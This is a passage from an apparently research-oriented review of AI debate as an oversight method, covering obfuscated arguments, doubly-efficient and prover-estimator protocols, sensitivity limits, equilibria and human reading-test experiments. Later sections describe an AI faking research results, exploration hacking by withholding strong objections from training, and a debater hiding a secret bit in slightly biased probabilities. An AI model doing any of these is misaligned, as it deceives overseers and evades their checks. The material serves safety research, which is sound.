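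Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the opponent of an obfuscated argument "can do no better than random guessing" about where the error is. This applies only once someone has made such an argument, and doesn't establish how often that happens.

Many of the experiments with AI debaters that Shah and colleagues reviewed are poorly suited to testing what happens when the honest debater cannot find the flaw. They used a reading test in which the debaters see a whole text and the judge sees only short quotations from it. The honest debater can often refute a false claim about the text by quoting a passage, without having to search for a flaw in an argument with a thousand steps.

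Win rates wouldn't show how often the honest debater fails to find the flaw, because a verdict alone doesn't show whether the debater missed it or the judge decided wrongly. To measure this directly, researchers could use long arguments whose conclusions both debaters know to be false, and count how often the honest debater identifies a step that is actually wrong.

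## Rules that restore the guarantee, and which truths they give up

A debater who makes an obfuscated argument chooses how to divide up the problem, and the opponent must then find a flaw that neither debater can locate. Theorists have tried to remove this advantage by changing the rules. In doubly-efficient debate, a debater must write out every step of an argument. In prover-estimator debate, the opponent gives a probability for each subclaim and never has to say which one is false. Under rules that Li and colleagues published in 2026, the opponent either picks a subclaim at random or shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Each protocol has a proof that honesty wins, but the proof covers only some truths.

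### Writing out every step

The 2018 theorem allows the honest debater to do an exponential amount of work. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) looked for rules under which debating honestly takes little more work than answering the question. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge must be efficient.

The debaters use the method from the caffeine review. Alice writes out every step of an agreed procedure, Bob repeats the work and points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the procedure has T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, which for a million steps is about 20 million operations, up to a constant factor. The number of questions the judge must ask people doesn't grow with T.

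The honest debater wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power, because the liar no longer chooses how to divide up the problem. Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 is prime, and the debaters must use an agreed fast test for primes. To lie, Alice has to write down a wrong line of that test, and Bob will find it by running the test himself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the result as a guarantee that it is "easier to tell the truth than to lie".

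The protocol also deals with the drifting boat, where Alice picked a lucky wave every minute. Alice now states the probability that the next wave pushes the boat east. To decide the outcome, each debater gives a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If Alice gives 0.7 and Bob gives 0.6, the result is 0.3, which is below 0.5, so the boat moves east. As long as one debater chooses at random, the other can't influence the result. Alice can still lie about the probability, but Bob can stop the debate at any step and have the judge check it.

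Small errors in the probabilities of human answers can add up over a long procedure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit how strongly the final answer may depend on them. They set a number K such that if no human answer's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the final answer's probability changes by less than K points. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each answer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The mistakes barely change the share of yes answers. But each one changes whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, so that result comes out wrong 43% of the time.

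The published proof establishes that, for a given K, longer arguments don't need more human judgements. But the number needed is large, and it grows with K squared. With the constants in the proof, the judge would ask people the disputed question about 20 million times even if K were one.

The main drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that the debater must write everything down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. In an ordinary debate, a reviewer could question one function and the AI could defend it. In doubly-efficient debate, the AI must first document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. Some correct answers may have no human-checkable argument short enough to write out, and the theorem doesn't cover those.

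### Putting probabilities on subclaims

Prover-estimator debate lets the debaters leave most of the argument unwritten. Alice is the prover, who defends an answer, and Bob is the estimator. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the claim under discussion into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates the probability that each subclaim is true.
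4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with that subclaim until they reach one that the judge can decide.

Alice receives a small opening reward that is larger on average the more probability Bob gives to her answer. After that, each round compares Bob's earlier estimate for a claim with what his new estimates for its subclaims imply. If the two differ, Alice gains points if she named the direction of the error correctly and loses points if she did not. The last round compares Bob's estimate with the judge's decision instead. Later rounds count for more, so that an honest Alice can make up for earlier losses when Bob finally contradicts himself or the judge.

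To see how this helps against obfuscation, suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with ten subclaims. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the conclusion a probability of 0% and each subclaim 90%. Alice has to find a mistake in his numbers. If she says that 90% is too low for a subclaim, she gains 0.1 points in the nine cases out of ten where the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 points in the tenth. Her average gain is zero, and it is also zero if she says that 90% is too high.

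Bob's estimates must also be consistent. If ten independent subclaims each had a 90% chance of being true, all ten would be true about 35% of the time, and Alice could point out that 0% was too low for the conclusion. Bob can avoid this because the rules let each estimate depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true. He gives the first subclaim 9/10, the second 8/9 if the first is true, and so on, down to 0 for the tenth if the first nine are all true. Each subclaim still has a 90% chance overall, but the ten are never all true.

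The theorem has two halves, which complexity theorists call completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest Alice can secure a reward, R, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that, whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her average reward close to R times the share of questions she answers correctly. If she lies on one question in ten, she gets at most about 0.9R. She therefore does best by being honest on nearly all questions, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that Bob exposes any particular lie.

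Soundness requires Bob to know roughly what Alice knows. If Alice knew which of the ten subclaims was false and Bob didn't, she could pick that one, say that 90% was too high, and collect 0.9 points while defending a false conclusion. Geoffrey Irving made this requirement explicit in the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Using the same model for both roles should help, but a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

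The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob of manageable size exists, not how to find his strategy. It constructs the strategy by starting with rough estimates and correcting them wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. After relatively few corrections, she no longer can. But each correction uses the true answers, which aren't available, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that nobody can run this procedure. Training would have to find Bob some other way. His size also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so Alice can only use a few at a time.

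### Why fragile arguments fail safely

Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice. Suppose a true conclusion needs 100 subclaims, all true. Bob gives the conclusion 0% and each subclaim 99%, as if exactly one of them were false. Alice knows they are all true, but whichever one she picks, Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point.

Completeness therefore requires stability, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities must not change the conclusion's probability much. The argument with 100 essential subclaims is unstable because doubts of one point each can move the conclusion by 100 points. If a conclusion instead rests on most of the evidence pointing the same way, Bob has to doubt many pieces substantially before he can deny it, and Alice can then profit from his errors.

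Soundness doesn't require stability. If Alice makes an unstable argument for a false answer, Bob can still keep her reward low enough that she gains nothing on average. But a correct argument may fail if it is unstable, and users then lose a true answer. Brown-Cohen and Irving conclude that stability is needed for usefulness but not for safety.

An exception occurs when developers try to make an argument stable by adding evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed taking a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence, a technique that John von Neumann used in the 1950s to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. Like a vote among judges, this fails if the errors are shared, for example because every piece of evidence relies on the same dataset. The protocol can't detect shared errors, so safety then depends on someone knowing that the evidence is independent.

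Barnes, whose experiments had revealed the obfuscation problem, was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should change many minds about how serious the problem is. In the comments on the 2025 post, she wrote that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. She had never doubted that ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated would be safe. The difficulty was doing so without also rejecting honest arguments, and stability excludes any proof that needs all of its steps to be correct.

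She saw two remaining hopes. One was that obfuscated arguments would be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because most things debaters know have a compact, stable argument. The honest debaters in her experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. The other was a protocol that can recognise when debaters would easily find a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians, for example, can quickly tell whether a lemma about prime numbers is plausible, but they have no comparable sense of where the factors of RSA-2048 lie.

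### Ninety-nine papers

Li and colleagues handle the same class of stable arguments with simpler rules. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true, and her answers must imply her conclusion. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on it. In the final round, the judge decides whether Alice's answer to a single question is correct.

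Suppose an AI has written a social science paper that relies on a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 of them do. If the assumption fails this test, at most 49 papers are sound and support it, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Even if Bob doesn't know which papers are bad, he has about a 1/4 chance of catching her by picking one of the 66 at random.

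If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, she needs only one false claim to create a false majority, and Bob's chance of catching it falls to 1/50. The table also covers the case where each paper rests on 99 further subclaims, and each of those on another 99, with the same pattern at every level.

| What the conclusion needs | Subclaims Alice says are true | Fewest errors behind a false conclusion | Chance of catching a lie, one level | Chance, three levels |
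|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99 | 99 | 50 | About 1/2 | About 1/8 |
| Majority of 99 | 66 | 17 | About 1/4 | About 1/64 |
| Majority of 99 | 50 | 1 | 1/50 | 1/125,000 |
| All 99 | 99 | 1 | 1/99 | 1/970,299 |

With a 1/64 chance of catching a lie in each debate, 191 debates are enough to catch it with 95% probability. The tree has 99³ = 970,299 questions at the bottom, so the debaters examine only a tiny part of it. But if the conclusion needs every subclaim, a random search is no faster than going through the whole tree.

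This guarantee is a worst-case one. It holds for every question and whatever strategy Alice uses, while the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. An honest Alice with a sufficiently insensitive argument always wins, whatever Bob does.

### Measuring sensitivity

The measure that Bob calculates is called fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose answers would reverse the conclusion if all of them changed. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least one. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight that makes this possible:

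ρ = min Σ tᵢ, where Σ tᵢ over the subclaims in B is at least 1 for every sensitive block B

With 66 supporting papers out of 99, a sensitive block must contain at least 17 of the 66. Bob can therefore give each supporting paper a weight of 1/17, which makes ρ equal to 66/17, or about 3.9. As the collection grows with the same two-thirds majority, ρ approaches four. If all 99 subclaims are essential, each is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of one, so ρ is 99.

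Bob then picks subclaims in proportion to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a sensitive block, so his chance of picking one of them is at least 1/ρ. His chance of picking a wrong answer at every one of d levels is at least 1/ρᵈ.

An argument can have a low ρ even if it depends entirely on one subclaim. Suppose the conclusion also requires that a particular dataset is genuine. Bob gives that subclaim a weight of one, and ρ rises only from 3.9 to 4.9. He then checks the dataset about 20% of the time and each paper about 1% of the time. A crucial subclaim is easy to protect if everyone knows which one it is, but protection becomes difficult when an error in any one of many subclaims would overturn the conclusion.

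Fractional block sensitivity also appears in the corrected theorem for prover-estimator debate. The original theorem defined stability using Bob's conditional probability for each subclaim, given the earlier ones. By July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues had corrected it to use his overall probability for each subclaim. Under that definition, stability is equivalent to a limit on fractional block sensitivity.

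The difference matters because Bob's doubts may be linked. Suppose he thinks each of the 66 papers has a 10% chance of being bad. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least 17 papers are bad is only about 1 in 5,000. But Bob could claim a 39% chance that exactly 17 papers, chosen at random, are bad. Each paper still has a 10% chance of being bad, yet the majority now fails 39% of the time. Fractional block sensitivity allows for the most damaging combination of this kind.

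It also determines how strongly prover-estimator debate rewards honesty. With ρ equal to four and three levels of subclaims, the guaranteed reward R is 1/4⁴, or 1/256 of a point, while the last round can be worth up to a full point. If Alice lies on one question in ten, she loses only about 0.0004 points per debate compared with always being honest. Honest play is best in theory, but with a difference this small, training a model to prefer it might take a great many debates.

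### Why better rules alone won't help

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Suppose an argument has d levels, every step has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, and all the questions at the bottom are different. Then such a protocol needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ human answers to be right with probability 1 − ε, whether the conclusion is true or false. Being right 95% of the time takes at least 58 answers when ρᵈ is 64, and at least 873,270 when it is 970,299.

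The limit applies even if Bob is honest and helps the judge, as in the special case with one false step in 1,000. It counts every human answer that Bob or the judge uses. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one answer because it counts only the judge's. Bob must first predict what people would say at every step, so here he would go through all 970,299 questions himself.

The limit applies to each particular argument, not just the hardest ones in a class. Alice may still find another argument for the same conclusion with a lower ρ. Li and colleagues suggest two other ways around the limit. Bob might use his ability to solve the same problems as Alice to work out where she is likely to have made a mistake. Or theorists might assume something about human judgement that lets them predict one answer from others. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could fully read the "code" behind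 a person's judgement.

### Which truths can still win

Under these rules, truth can win even if no one finds the flaw in a false argument. Bob calculates weights and draws a subclaim at random, which a short program could do. This catches the liar because a false conclusion with apparently strong support needs many false subclaims. This version of the premise is weaker than the refutation version, but it requires less of the opponent, who no longer has to find the error.

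*How to Avoid Debate* goes further and removes the opponent. Suppose a conclusion would stay the same even if 5% of the human answers behind it were wrong. A single AI commits to all the answers cryptographically, so it can't change them later, and the judge then checks 40 at random. If more than 5% are wrong, the judge has at most a 13% chance of missing them all. This works only when a few wrong answers can't change the conclusion. If 67 subclaims were equally likely to be checked, the judge would usually miss a single fake dataset, but the weights that Li and colleagues use direct more checks to it.

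Important truths can also have fragile support. One sentence can make a legal contract wrong, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite companies and governments that lost millions over misplaced commas. If all 1,000 sentences of a contract must be correct, ρ is 1,000, and an honest Alice who says the contract is sound would lose under a limit of four. Doubly-efficient debate can handle this case if Alice can justify every sentence in writing and Bob can check them all.

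Extra evidence doesn't necessarily help. Suppose an argument has 100 essential steps, and Alice supports each one with three checks, at least two of which must succeed. To hide one false step, she has to lie about two of the 300 checks. Testing one check at random catches her with probability 1/150, compared with 1/100 if each step had only one check. Majority votes protect against scattered mistakes, but Alice can put all her false answers on the same step.

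Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural. They argue that if every step relies on a fuzzy human judgement, one should be very suspicious of a conclusion that any single mistake would overturn. Scientists who combine many studies often take a similar precaution, leaving out each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. The argument justifies caution about a narrow majority of papers, but it is less persuasive for mathematical proofs, which can be correct even though they depend on every step.

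A limit on sensitivity can also tempt Alice to exaggerate. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, and the limit on ρ is four. If Alice reports this accurately, she loses at once, because the limit requires her to claim that at least 66 papers agree with each other. She can defend the true conclusion by adding 16 false supporters, which Bob would catch with a single draw 24% of the time, or the false conclusion by denying 17 real supporters, which he would catch 26% of the time. Alice does far better with either lie than with an accurate report, and the true conclusion has almost no advantage over the false one. With 20 draws, Bob would catch either lie more than 99% of the time, but Alice would still lose if she reported accurately.

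## What an honest equilibrium guarantees

When honesty is an equilibrium, a debater that starts lying while its opponent stays honest gains nothing. But it may lose nothing either, and there may be a second equilibrium in which both debaters lie. How much protection an honest equilibrium offers depends on what kind it is, how much a debater loses by each lie, and how closely real debaters approach it.

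### Nash, Stackelberg and dominant strategies

Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between the main kinds of guarantee. In its only Nash equilibrium, the kind described so far, both players choose each move at random with equal probability. A dominant strategy is one that does at least as well as any other whatever the opponent does. Random play is not dominant, because paper does better against someone who always plays rock.

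In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it before replying. In rock-paper-scissors, a follower can beat "always rock" with paper and "always scissors" with rock, but no single move beats both, so the follower's success depends on knowing what the leader will do.

Doubly-efficient debate, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it, gives a dominant-strategy guarantee, meaning that the honest debater has one strategy that probably wins against any opponent. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for their protocol, provided the debate runs enough times.

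Prover-estimator debate gives a Stackelberg guarantee with Alice as the leader, because Bob's reply to a dishonest Alice depends on her strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct Bob by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, so her strategy must be fixed first. If she then changes it, the same Bob may no longer be able to answer her.

| Protocol | Guarantee | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
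| Original debate, unlimited computing power | Dominant | Every question in PSPACE, with a suitable judge |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Dominant | Every question whose full argument the debaters can write out |
| Prover-estimator debate | Stackelberg | On average over questions, if most have stable arguments |
| Random checks with a sensitivity limit | Dominant, after repetition | Every question with a sufficiently insensitive argument |

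### What near-optimal play allows

Trained debaters will at best come close to an equilibrium. How often they can lie depends on how much each lie lowers their score. If a lie loses a debater half a point on average, a debater within 0.01 points of the best possible score can lie on at most 2% of questions. If a lie loses only 0.01 points, the debater can lie on all of them.

In the protocol with random checks, a single debate may have only a 1/64 chance of catching a lie when the sensitivity limit is four and there are three levels of subclaims. If Alice always lied, she could then win 98.4% of debates, only 1.6 percentage points less than if she were honest. Requiring her to win 191 debates in a row on each question makes every lie fail about 95% of the time. If she then fails on no more than 1.6% of questions, she can be lying on at most about 1.7% of them.

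The guarantee for prover-estimator debate requires play even closer to optimal. With the same sensitivity and number of levels, Alice must be within 1/25,600 of a point of optimal play for the theorem to guarantee that over 95% of her answers are correct. Her arguments must also be stable on all but one in 25,600 questions, and she must know the answers to her subclaims equally often. With ten levels, the permitted shortfall is about 1 in 419 million. A debater that falls further short may still be honest, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

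The protocols also differ in how they handle debaters of unequal strength. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side can be much weaker than its opponent, as long as it can carry out the agreed procedure. In prover-estimator debate, a very powerful Bob is no threat to an honest Alice, but Bob may need far more computing power than a dishonest Alice.

The proof's limit on Bob's size includes a factor of 128 if Alice uses two subclaims per round, and over ten billion if she uses ten. The 95% guarantee above multiplies that by about 655 million. The proof needs a Bob this large, but a much smaller one may be enough in practice.

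### When the winning answer is true

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) ask which questions have truthful equilibria under a given set of rules. They call a debate truth-promoting if the winning answer is correct at every Nash equilibrium, in every possible state of the world. One weaker version allows the answer to be off by up to ε, and another requires only that the error be small on average.

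They studied this in a simple model called feature debate, inspired by the experiment with handwritten digits. The world is a long list of facts, and the answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1, such as a probability. Both debaters know all the facts and give their answers at the same time. They then take turns revealing facts until each has revealed N of them. The judge forms an opinion, and the debater whose answer is closer to it wins by the difference between the two answers' distances from it.

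Debaters can withhold facts but not misreport them, because the opponent could point out a false claim and the judge could check it. The judge updates its opinion correctly on each fact, but treats the facts as if they had been picked at random, rather than chosen by a debater to help its own side.

If the answer depends on at most N facts, the debate is truth-promoting. Either debater can reveal all of them alone, so the judge reaches the correct answer whatever the opponent does, and a debater who gave that answer beats one who gave any other. Competition gives the honest debater a reason to reveal the facts, but the proof doesn't depend on the opponent revealing any.

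With more facts than that, the debaters may do best to predict what the judge will believe, even if it isn't true. Suppose a judge starts with even odds that a suspect is guilty. Four independent clues multiply the odds of guilt by 8, 4, 2 and 2, and two others divide them by 4 and 2. Together, the six clues give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94%. If each debater can show only two clues and shows the strongest, the odds end at 4 to 1, or 80%. A debater that answered 94% would lose to one that answered 80%.

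Kovařík and Carey also found cases where a short debate gets close to the truth. If the possible answers differ by at most one, and each fact on the list can affect the answer only half as much as the one before, 16 rounds reduce the error to at most 1/16, even if each statement reveals only one binary digit of a fact.

### Five random bits

Suppose the answer is 1 if an odd number of five random bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the correct answer is 1. Each debater can reveal four facts.

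Alice answers 1 and reveals the first four bits. The judge has seen three ones, but the last bit is equally likely to keep the total odd or make it even, so the judge's estimate stays at one half. Bob could reveal the last bit, but he shows irrelevant facts instead. If his answer was one half, he beats Alice by half a point. So both debaters do best by answering one half, which is never correct. If each could reveal five facts, Alice would show all the bits and beat Bob by half a point.

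An answer of one half could look like an admission of ignorance. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward debaters that admit ignorance and successfully justify it, since some questions will be too hard to settle. But they also warned that debate becomes useless if a debater can always argue that nobody can know the answer. Here the judge correctly learns that the debate can't settle the question, even though both debaters know the answer is 1.

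On other questions, the judge ends up confident in the wrong answer. Suppose a machine part is safe only if it passes five tests, and a random part has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing each one. The part has passed all five, but Alice can show only four of the results. The judge still thinks there is a 99.9% chance that it failed the fifth, so Bob wins by saying it is unsafe.

A dishonest debater can also waste the honest one's time. If Alice can make ten statements and needs six to prove her case, Bob can defeat her with one plausible objection that takes five statements to answer.

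These failures depend partly on the rules of feature debate. If Alice could state all five bits in a single claim, Bob would have to point to a wrong bit, and the judge could check it. Kovařík and Carey left such claims out of their model, though they considered them critical to the success of debate.

The rule for choosing a winner could also change. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) starts from the idea that the side that is right usually has more and better arguments available. In one of its examples, a politician consults two economists and designs a game to measure how freely each can choose supporting cases, for instance by naming a decade at random and asking both for a case from it. An economist with evidence from nine of ten decades would usually have one, while an economist with a single striking case usually would not.

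### The advantage of speaking last

The bits can also make a judge swing between confident opinions. Suppose each of the five bits has a 1% chance of being 1, but all five are 1. Before seeing any, the judge thinks there is a 5% chance that the number of ones is odd. As the debaters reveal the bits one at a time, the judge's estimate rises to 96%, falls to 3%, rises to 98%, falls to 1% and then reaches 100%. If the debate stops early, whoever spoke last has probably won.

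Kovařík and Carey suggest treating it as a warning sign when the judge's final opinion depends on who speaks last. Suppose that opinion is 0.3 when one side speaks last and 0.7 when the other does. In their model, both numbers are optimal answers, so at least one of them is wrong by 0.2 or more. Developers can run this test without knowing the true answer.

The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits fits this pattern. Irving and colleagues trained its judge on randomly chosen pixels, so, like the judge in feature debate, it didn't account for debaters choosing what to show. They kept the judge fixed while the debaters' search program tried 10,000 continuations per move.

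| Pixels | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Liar must name its digit: honest side wins | Liar can adapt: honest side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, honest side first | 59.4% | 87.4% | 67.4% |
| 6, honest side second | 59.4% | 90.4% | 81.5% |
| 4, honest side first | 48.2% | 83.8% | 51.0% |
| 4, honest side second | 48.2% | 86.7% | 68.4% |

Averaged over both speaking orders, the honest player won 88.9% of six-pixel games against a committed liar and 74.4% against a free one. A free liar can reveal pixels that fit several wrong digits and wait to see which one the judge favours. Speaking second raised a player's win rate by about three percentage points when the liar was committed, and by 14 to 17 points when the liar was free.

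The experiment also shows why a high win rate is different from an honest equilibrium. With six pixels and a committed liar, some lie won on about 11% of images, and for those images lying was the best strategy the search could find.

A debate can fail even when the speaking order makes no difference. With five fair random bits, the judge's opinion is one half no matter who speaks last, and the answer is still wrong. Under suitable rules, the order need not matter in a successful debate either. In the model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues used to measure how little a judge must read, the honest side can force the correct verdict, and changing who starts changes the number of bits the judge must read by at most one.

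### More than one equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player's average score is the same in every Nash equilibrium. So if some equilibria are honest and others are not, the debaters' scores can't show whether they have reached an honest one.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) analyses zero-sum debates in which debaters can send any message without a direct penalty and the judge decides how to interpret the messages. In that model, the judge makes as many mistakes as it would without a debate, an outcome economists call a babbling equilibrium. The debaters have no reason to say anything informative when the judge ignores them, so the judge has no reason to start listening.

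Irving and colleagues had illustrated the same difficulty with a coin toss, which two debaters can't usefully argue about if nobody ever reveals the result. The protocols with honesty proofs avoid this by letting the judge check something, such as a number, a pixel or a step in an argument.

Demski's scoring rule in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* also allows several equilibria. A debater loses two points when its argument is defeated and nothing when it concedes. Honest debaters concede as soon as they see that their opponent is right. But if every argument has a convincing false reply, a debater that distrusts its opponent should also concede early to avoid repeated losses. Short debates therefore don't show that the debaters are honest, and they give the debaters little practice at refuting lies.

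### From an equilibrium to a deployed system

An honest equilibrium describes how debaters behave in a game, so developers still need a way to infer from it what an AI will do at work. Buhl and colleagues propose one in their sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. They imagine a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The AI works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, doing what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

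Their argument has four steps:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the whole game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers on at most a small fraction of questions.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

If the error rate is at most 1% and the AI takes 1,000 actions before the reset, it will take at most ten bad actions on average. The company has a wide margin if sabotage takes 100 bad actions to succeed, but the argument fails if it takes only five.

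Buhl and colleagues assume that the AI makes its errors where they do the most harm. They need this assumption because the equilibrium applies to the AI's policy across all debates, not to each debate separately. A policy can be close to optimal on average and still give wrong answers on the questions that matter most.

Each step needs further assumptions. Training could fail to reach the intended equilibrium if a model avoids certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them, which is called exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a strong objection that it doesn't want people to learn about. Buhl and colleagues therefore require evidence that the model isn't passing up high rewards, but they don't know how to get robust evidence of this.

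Their case for the second step is indirect, because nobody can check all the system's answers. They compare debate with an imaginary process that explores every argument and counterargument and asks human judges, or simulations of them, about every path. Debate must give nearly the same answers as this process, and matching it requires stable arguments and a protocol that defeats obfuscation. The process must also usually find the truth, so the judges can't make large systematic errors.

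Even a complete search might miss an argument that switches between two meanings of a word, as some arguments did with "the ice" in the physics debates. Cross-examination can expose the switch, but the safety case relies on prover-estimator debate, which doesn't include cross-examination. Buhl and colleagues hope that later protocols will combine the two.

For the third step, the company uses debates to evaluate every action the AI takes during use and regularly retrains it on the results. The fourth step assumes that successive runs can't coordinate, since small errors could otherwise add up. The company also holds several debates about each paper and uses it only if it passes them all.

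Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques can support a strong safety argument of this kind. Their sketch also applies only where a few mistakes are tolerable. If a single action could cause a catastrophe, a 1% error rate would offer little reassurance, and retraining afterwards would be too late.

### Honest debaters with hidden aims

The safety case defines honesty as giving correct answers. In September 2026, Holland and colleagues argued that debaters can meet this standard while pursuing a hidden aim. Suppose a debater must show that a bridge is unsafe. It could choose evidence that also suggests poor maintenance caused the damage, although nobody asked about the cause. The verdict would be correct and every statement accurate, but the judge might also adopt the debater's chosen view of the cause.

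Holland and colleagues call this task-admissible latent optimisation. It is possible whenever several winning strategies have different side effects. For example, suppose an AI must find any marked entry in a long list. If both halves of the list contain marked entries, it can use a secret bit to choose which half to search. Its answer is correct either way, but reveals something about the secret to anyone who knows which half stands for which value of the bit.

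The problem has been studied mathematically in doubly-efficient debate, where Alice reports a probability at every step. The judge must tolerate small errors, because even honest estimates vary. Alice can therefore encode her secret bit by raising all her probabilities slightly if it is +1 and lowering them slightly if it is −1. Bob gains nothing by objecting to a report within the permitted error, because the judge would probably accept the report and rule for Alice.

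For small biases, Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the underlying procedure answers yes. The amount of information the transcript is guaranteed to reveal about her secret grows in proportion to Δ²T, where Δ is the bias and T is the number of steps, until a substantial part of the secret is revealed. If she halves the bias, she needs four times as many steps to guarantee the same amount of information.

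This channel is slow. When an argument's sensitivity K is one, the theorem covers biases below 1/2,400, and at that size Δ²T reaches one only after about 5.8 million steps. The result measures the information in the transcript, not whether it persuades anyone. The bridge example may be a more practical concern, since a debater that openly selects evidence could influence a judge with a few sentences.

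As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge the average error over a window of recent steps. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a steady bias. When K is 1, a 256-step window is enough to catch a bias of 1/2,400. In their theorem, an unbiased Alice with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one with a large enough steady bias wins less than 1%.

Checking the whole window is more work for the judge, and the theorem covers only a constant bias in one direction. Alice could use a smaller bias, or keep switching its direction in a pattern her intended reader knows, so that the average stays near zero.

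Buhl and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their safety case. A research paper could contain only true claims and still mislead, so a debate about whether it contains false claims might approve it. They propose also debating the steps the AI takes while preparing the paper, which could expose a misleading choice of experiment. They expect to need other methods for choices that look harmless individually but cause harm together.

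## Whether an opponent helps judges reach the truth

Proofs about debate rest on assumptions about what the judge knows and how well the debaters play, but experimenters have to work with people and language models that miss evidence, lose patience or argue badly. In the usual design, a judge sees a question with one right and one wrong answer, and two debaters each defend one of the answers. If the refutation version of the premise holds, judges should choose correctly more often after hearing both sides than after hearing only one. The debaters in the best-known experiments were either people or language models that were told to win but not trained to do so with reinforcement learning.

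### Reading tests with human debaters

Many of these experiments use QuALITY, a collection of hard reading-comprehension questions, mostly about science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Someone with enough time can find the answer in the story, but someone who hasn't seen the story can do little better than guess. Experimenters can therefore create an expert and a novice by showing the story to only one of them.

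For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 experienced writers to read stories and argue for assigned answers, about half of which were wrong. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with up to three short excerpts. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer. The 194 judges, recruited online, had 90 seconds to search the story. In some tasks they also saw both sides' excerpts, and in others both the excerpts and the arguments. Judges did best when they saw the excerpts without the arguments and worst when they saw neither.

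The writers hadn't seen each other's arguments, so they couldn't refute them. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 carefully selected judges up to five minutes per decision. The judges answered 72.2% of questions correctly with the arguments and 74.8% with only the excerpts, a difference that could be due to chance. When wrong answers carried a larger penalty, the judges abstained more often, but the arguments still made no clear difference.

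These results are only weak evidence against the refutation version. The judges could look for the answer themselves, and the arguments failed to help only relative to excerpts that both sides had chosen. Those excerpts already gave judges some of the benefit of opponents competing to find evidence, so the comparison measured only what the arguments added.

Michael and colleagues hid the entire story from the judge. Their 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could quote up to 250 characters per turn, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so the judge could trust them. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, losing a few points for each extra round.

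Michael and colleagues found that judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, and judges saw an average of 3.5% of the story, compared with 5.8% in consultancies.

The judges' mistakes help explain the difference. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest side missed useful evidence. In 33% of them, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, before anyone could answer the argument that persuaded them.

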